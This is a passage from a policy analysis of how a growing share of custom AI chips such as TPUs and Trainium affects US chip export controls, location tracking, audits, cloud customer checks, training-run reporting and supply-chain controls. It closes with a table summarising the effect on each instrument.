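The wording covers custom chips well because it applies to accelerators "designed or marketed" for data centers, so a chip counts even if its designer never offers it for sale. A foundry has duties under the text only if it also designs the chip. The text doesn't let the department require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

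Location software needs the cooperation of the chip's designer, which controls the firmware. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's cooperation alone would have covered 66 percent of the world's AI compute. In the 2030 scenario that follows the published forecasts, it would cover 54 percent. Nvidia and Google together would have covered 84 percent in 2025 and would cover 83 percent in 2030. To cover 90 percent, a government would have needed Nvidia, Google and AMD in 2025, and would also need Amazon in 2030.

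A government would therefore have less leverage over the fleet through a single vendor, but it would only have to deal with one more company. The technical work would grow faster than the negotiating, because each designer has its own firmware and engineers would have to build and test a separate system for each. Including smaller programs such as Meta's would add work but very little coverage.

Nvidia's cooperation may be easier to get than its trade group's public position suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him they could implement the bill's measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia put nothing in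 writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment. No similar account exists for Google or Amazon.

Audits and attestations depend more on who owns the chips than on who designs them. They suit a company like Google, which can list every TPU it has. But an attestation is a company's own claim, so officials need outside records to check it. If Microsoft reports how many GPUs it has in Malaysia, an official can compare the number with Nvidia's sales. To check Google's count of its own TPUs, the official would need delivery records from Broadcom or TSMC. The Huizenga text would let the department require those records, because it covers information from anyone involved in making or distributing an exported chip.

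Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require random ones. A company that knew the date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. This is a real weakness for loose servers, but it matters less for thousands of liquid-cooled TPUs wired together, which would be hard to remove and replace without anyone noticing.

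Location checks would also affect only a small part of the fleet. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute is in the United States, where the bill doesn't apply, and about 10 percent is in China. That leaves 18 percent in countries where a check could catch a diversion. The share is probably smaller for Trainium, since two American sites held about three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025.

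The bill wasn't law as of early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks' office, reported that the Senate's annual defense bill would include it and two others. Those were the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three.

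An industry group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI lobbied against the tracking bill in September, arguing that even the impression of government control would make foreign customers distrust American products (Roll Call). Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If Congress passed Huizenga's version that month, final regulations would be due about a year later.

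Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. If the law's definitions covered only GPUs, it would miss custom chips, which make up 37 percent of the fleet in the middle 2030 scenario.

### Smuggling and resale

Supporters of tracking argue that China has repeatedly smuggled or diverted advanced American chips (FDD Action, *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act*, 2026). The best-known cases, including Megaspeed, involve Nvidia chips, and Roll Call mentions efforts to stop Nvidia's B200s from reaching China through third countries. Nobody has published a comparable case for TPUs or Trainium.

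That is some evidence that custom chips are harder to smuggle, which makes sense because until 2026 almost nobody outside Google and Amazon had any to resell. A stolen TPU is also worth less than a stolen GPU, because it works best in large groups with Google's own network and software, while a GPU fits into an ordinary server and runs widely known software. But Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership estimates, so even the scale of GPU smuggling is uncertain, and a small flow of TPUs could go unnoticed.

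The argument will be weaker by 2030 if outside sales of TPUs and Trainium grow. Better software for TPUs would help illegitimate buyers as well as legitimate ones.

Financing could also create a second-hand market for TPUs. If Anthropic stopped paying for its leased TPUs, the lenders would have to find buyers for the racks. Even without a default, the five-year leases that Anthropic signed in 2026 will start to expire in about 2031, and hundreds of thousands of used TPUs could then change hands.

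### Checks on cloud customers and large training runs

Cloud providers can learn things that a chip vendor can't, such as who is renting the chips and how many hours the chips run. The November rule requires data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership by people in embargoed countries (Johnson). The January license conditions require Chinese buyers to screen their own remote users.

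Two bills would go further. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department more power to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad (Reuters). The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting is likely to work best where a provider has few large customers and a reputation to protect.

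A shift to custom chips makes customer checks on rented compute more effective, because far fewer companies rent out TPUs or Trainium than Nvidia GPUs. A customer with something to hide therefore has fewer chances to find a company that checks carelessly. Each new host, such as Oracle, adds another company that has to do the checks properly.

Customer checks don't cover a company's use of its own chips. The half of Google's AI compute that doesn't serve its cloud business, roughly an eighth of the world total at the end of 2025, has no outside customer to check. If governments want to know about large training runs there, they have to require the AI developer to report them, as the European Union does. Google would then be reporting on itself, but this problem comes from owning the chips, whoever designed them. Meta, which trains models on Nvidia GPUs that it owns, would also be reporting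 on itself.

A duty to report large training runs works on any chip if the provider converts hours of use into operations. For example, 10,000 Ironwoods running at a third of their peak speed would take about 76 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. The provider only needs to know the chip model, the hours and roughly how busy the chips were. But a provider that sees only part of a run could miss it, and Anthropic rents from several companies at once.

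The exemption for recommendation systems shows why it helps if the provider knows its chips well. A Chinese social media company could rent TPUs for its exempt work and then use them to train language models. The hardware would be the same, so the provider would have to notice the change from patterns of use.

### Agreements among compute owners

If a few companies own most of the world's compute, they could agree to limit certain training runs or to apply the same safety conditions to every tenant. An agreement among the five hyperscalers would have covered 71 percent of that compute at the end of 2025, but it could cover only 58 percent in 2030 if other companies own half of all custom compute. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to join as owners, but they are the companies whose training the agreement would most need to cover.

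Custom chips can reduce the number of parties that must sign an agreement. Google can make a promise about the TPUs in its own laboratory without asking anyone else. But an agreement covering a TPU rack that Anthropic leases might also need signatures from Anthropic, the company that finances the rack, and perhaps the owner of the building.

Checking that members keep their promises would be harder. In the middle 2030 scenario, an outside estimate of Google's TPUs that was 30 percent too low would miss nearly 100 million H100-equivalents, enough to make a limit on total compute nearly meaningless.

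The members could solve much of this problem by letting an auditor see delivery records from Broadcom, MediaTek and TSMC. Those companies supply several of the likely members, so their records would cover most of the group. But the records wouldn't show what the chips were doing, so an agreement about how companies train their models would still need inspections or reports from inside the data centers.

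### Factories, memory and equipment

Controls earlier in the supply chain depend much less on the split between custom and merchant chips, because TSMC makes most of both. A limit on what TSMC may make, and for whom, works the same way for a TPU as for a GPU.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses this position. The rule has foundries and packaging companies presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-center chips unless there is good evidence that they aren't. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when BIS hasn't approved or authorized the designer. The options depend on where the designer is located or where its parent company is headquartered (Morrison Foerster).

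Checks at the foundry matter more as more companies design chips. A foundry knows Nvidia and AMD well, but a new design firm could be working for a hidden Chinese customer. A ban on selling Nvidia's GPUs to ByteDance or Alibaba doesn't stop their own chip programs, but a foundry check can, unless they turn to SMIC in China.

High-bandwidth memory is another shared input, and US rules control it as a separate product. The split between custom and merchant chips has a small effect here because chips need different amounts of memory for the same computing power. An Ironwood has about 83 gigabytes per H100-equivalent and a GB300 about 115, so a fixed supply of memory would support about 1.4 times as much compute in Ironwoods as in GB300s. The ratio changes with each generation, and a Rubin needs only about 33 gigabytes per H100-equivalent. A control aimed only at TSMC and the memory makers would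 also miss some merchant chips, because Nvidia's Groq-based chips need neither TSMC nor high-bandwidth memory.

Equipment controls depend even less on who designs the chips. The MATCH Act would have the United States ask its allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and other adversaries. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls directly to that ally's companies. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, whose lithography machines print the patterns on chips (Roll Call). A machine that prints a TPU can also print a GPU or a phone processor, so the law's success would depend on the allies and on China's own toolmakers, not on how many TPUs Google installs.

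### Effects by instrument

The last column assumes that custom chips' share of the fleet rises from 24 percent to about 37 percent by 2030.

| Instrument | Where it applies | Effect of a higher custom share |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling chips to China | Designer or exporter | Small. The thresholds cover any designer, but custom chips are rarely for sale there |
| Licenses for chips rented abroad | Exporter and data-center operator | Stronger while designers run their own chips, little change once they sell them |
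| Location software | Designer's firmware | Somewhat weaker. Covering 90 percent of compute takes four designers instead of three |
| Audits and attestations | Owner of the chips | Mixed. Fewer hands to trace, but fewer independent sales records |
| Checks on cloud customers | Cloud provider | Stronger for rented chips, no effect on in-house use |
| Reports of large training runs | AI developer or cloud provider | Small. The same count of operations works on any chip |
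| Agreements among compute owners | Owners and large tenants | Weaker unless members share delivery records |
| Foundry and packaging checks | TSMC and similar companies | Small, with more designers to investigate |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Memory makers | Small, depending on memory per chip |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Equipment makers and their governments | Almost none |
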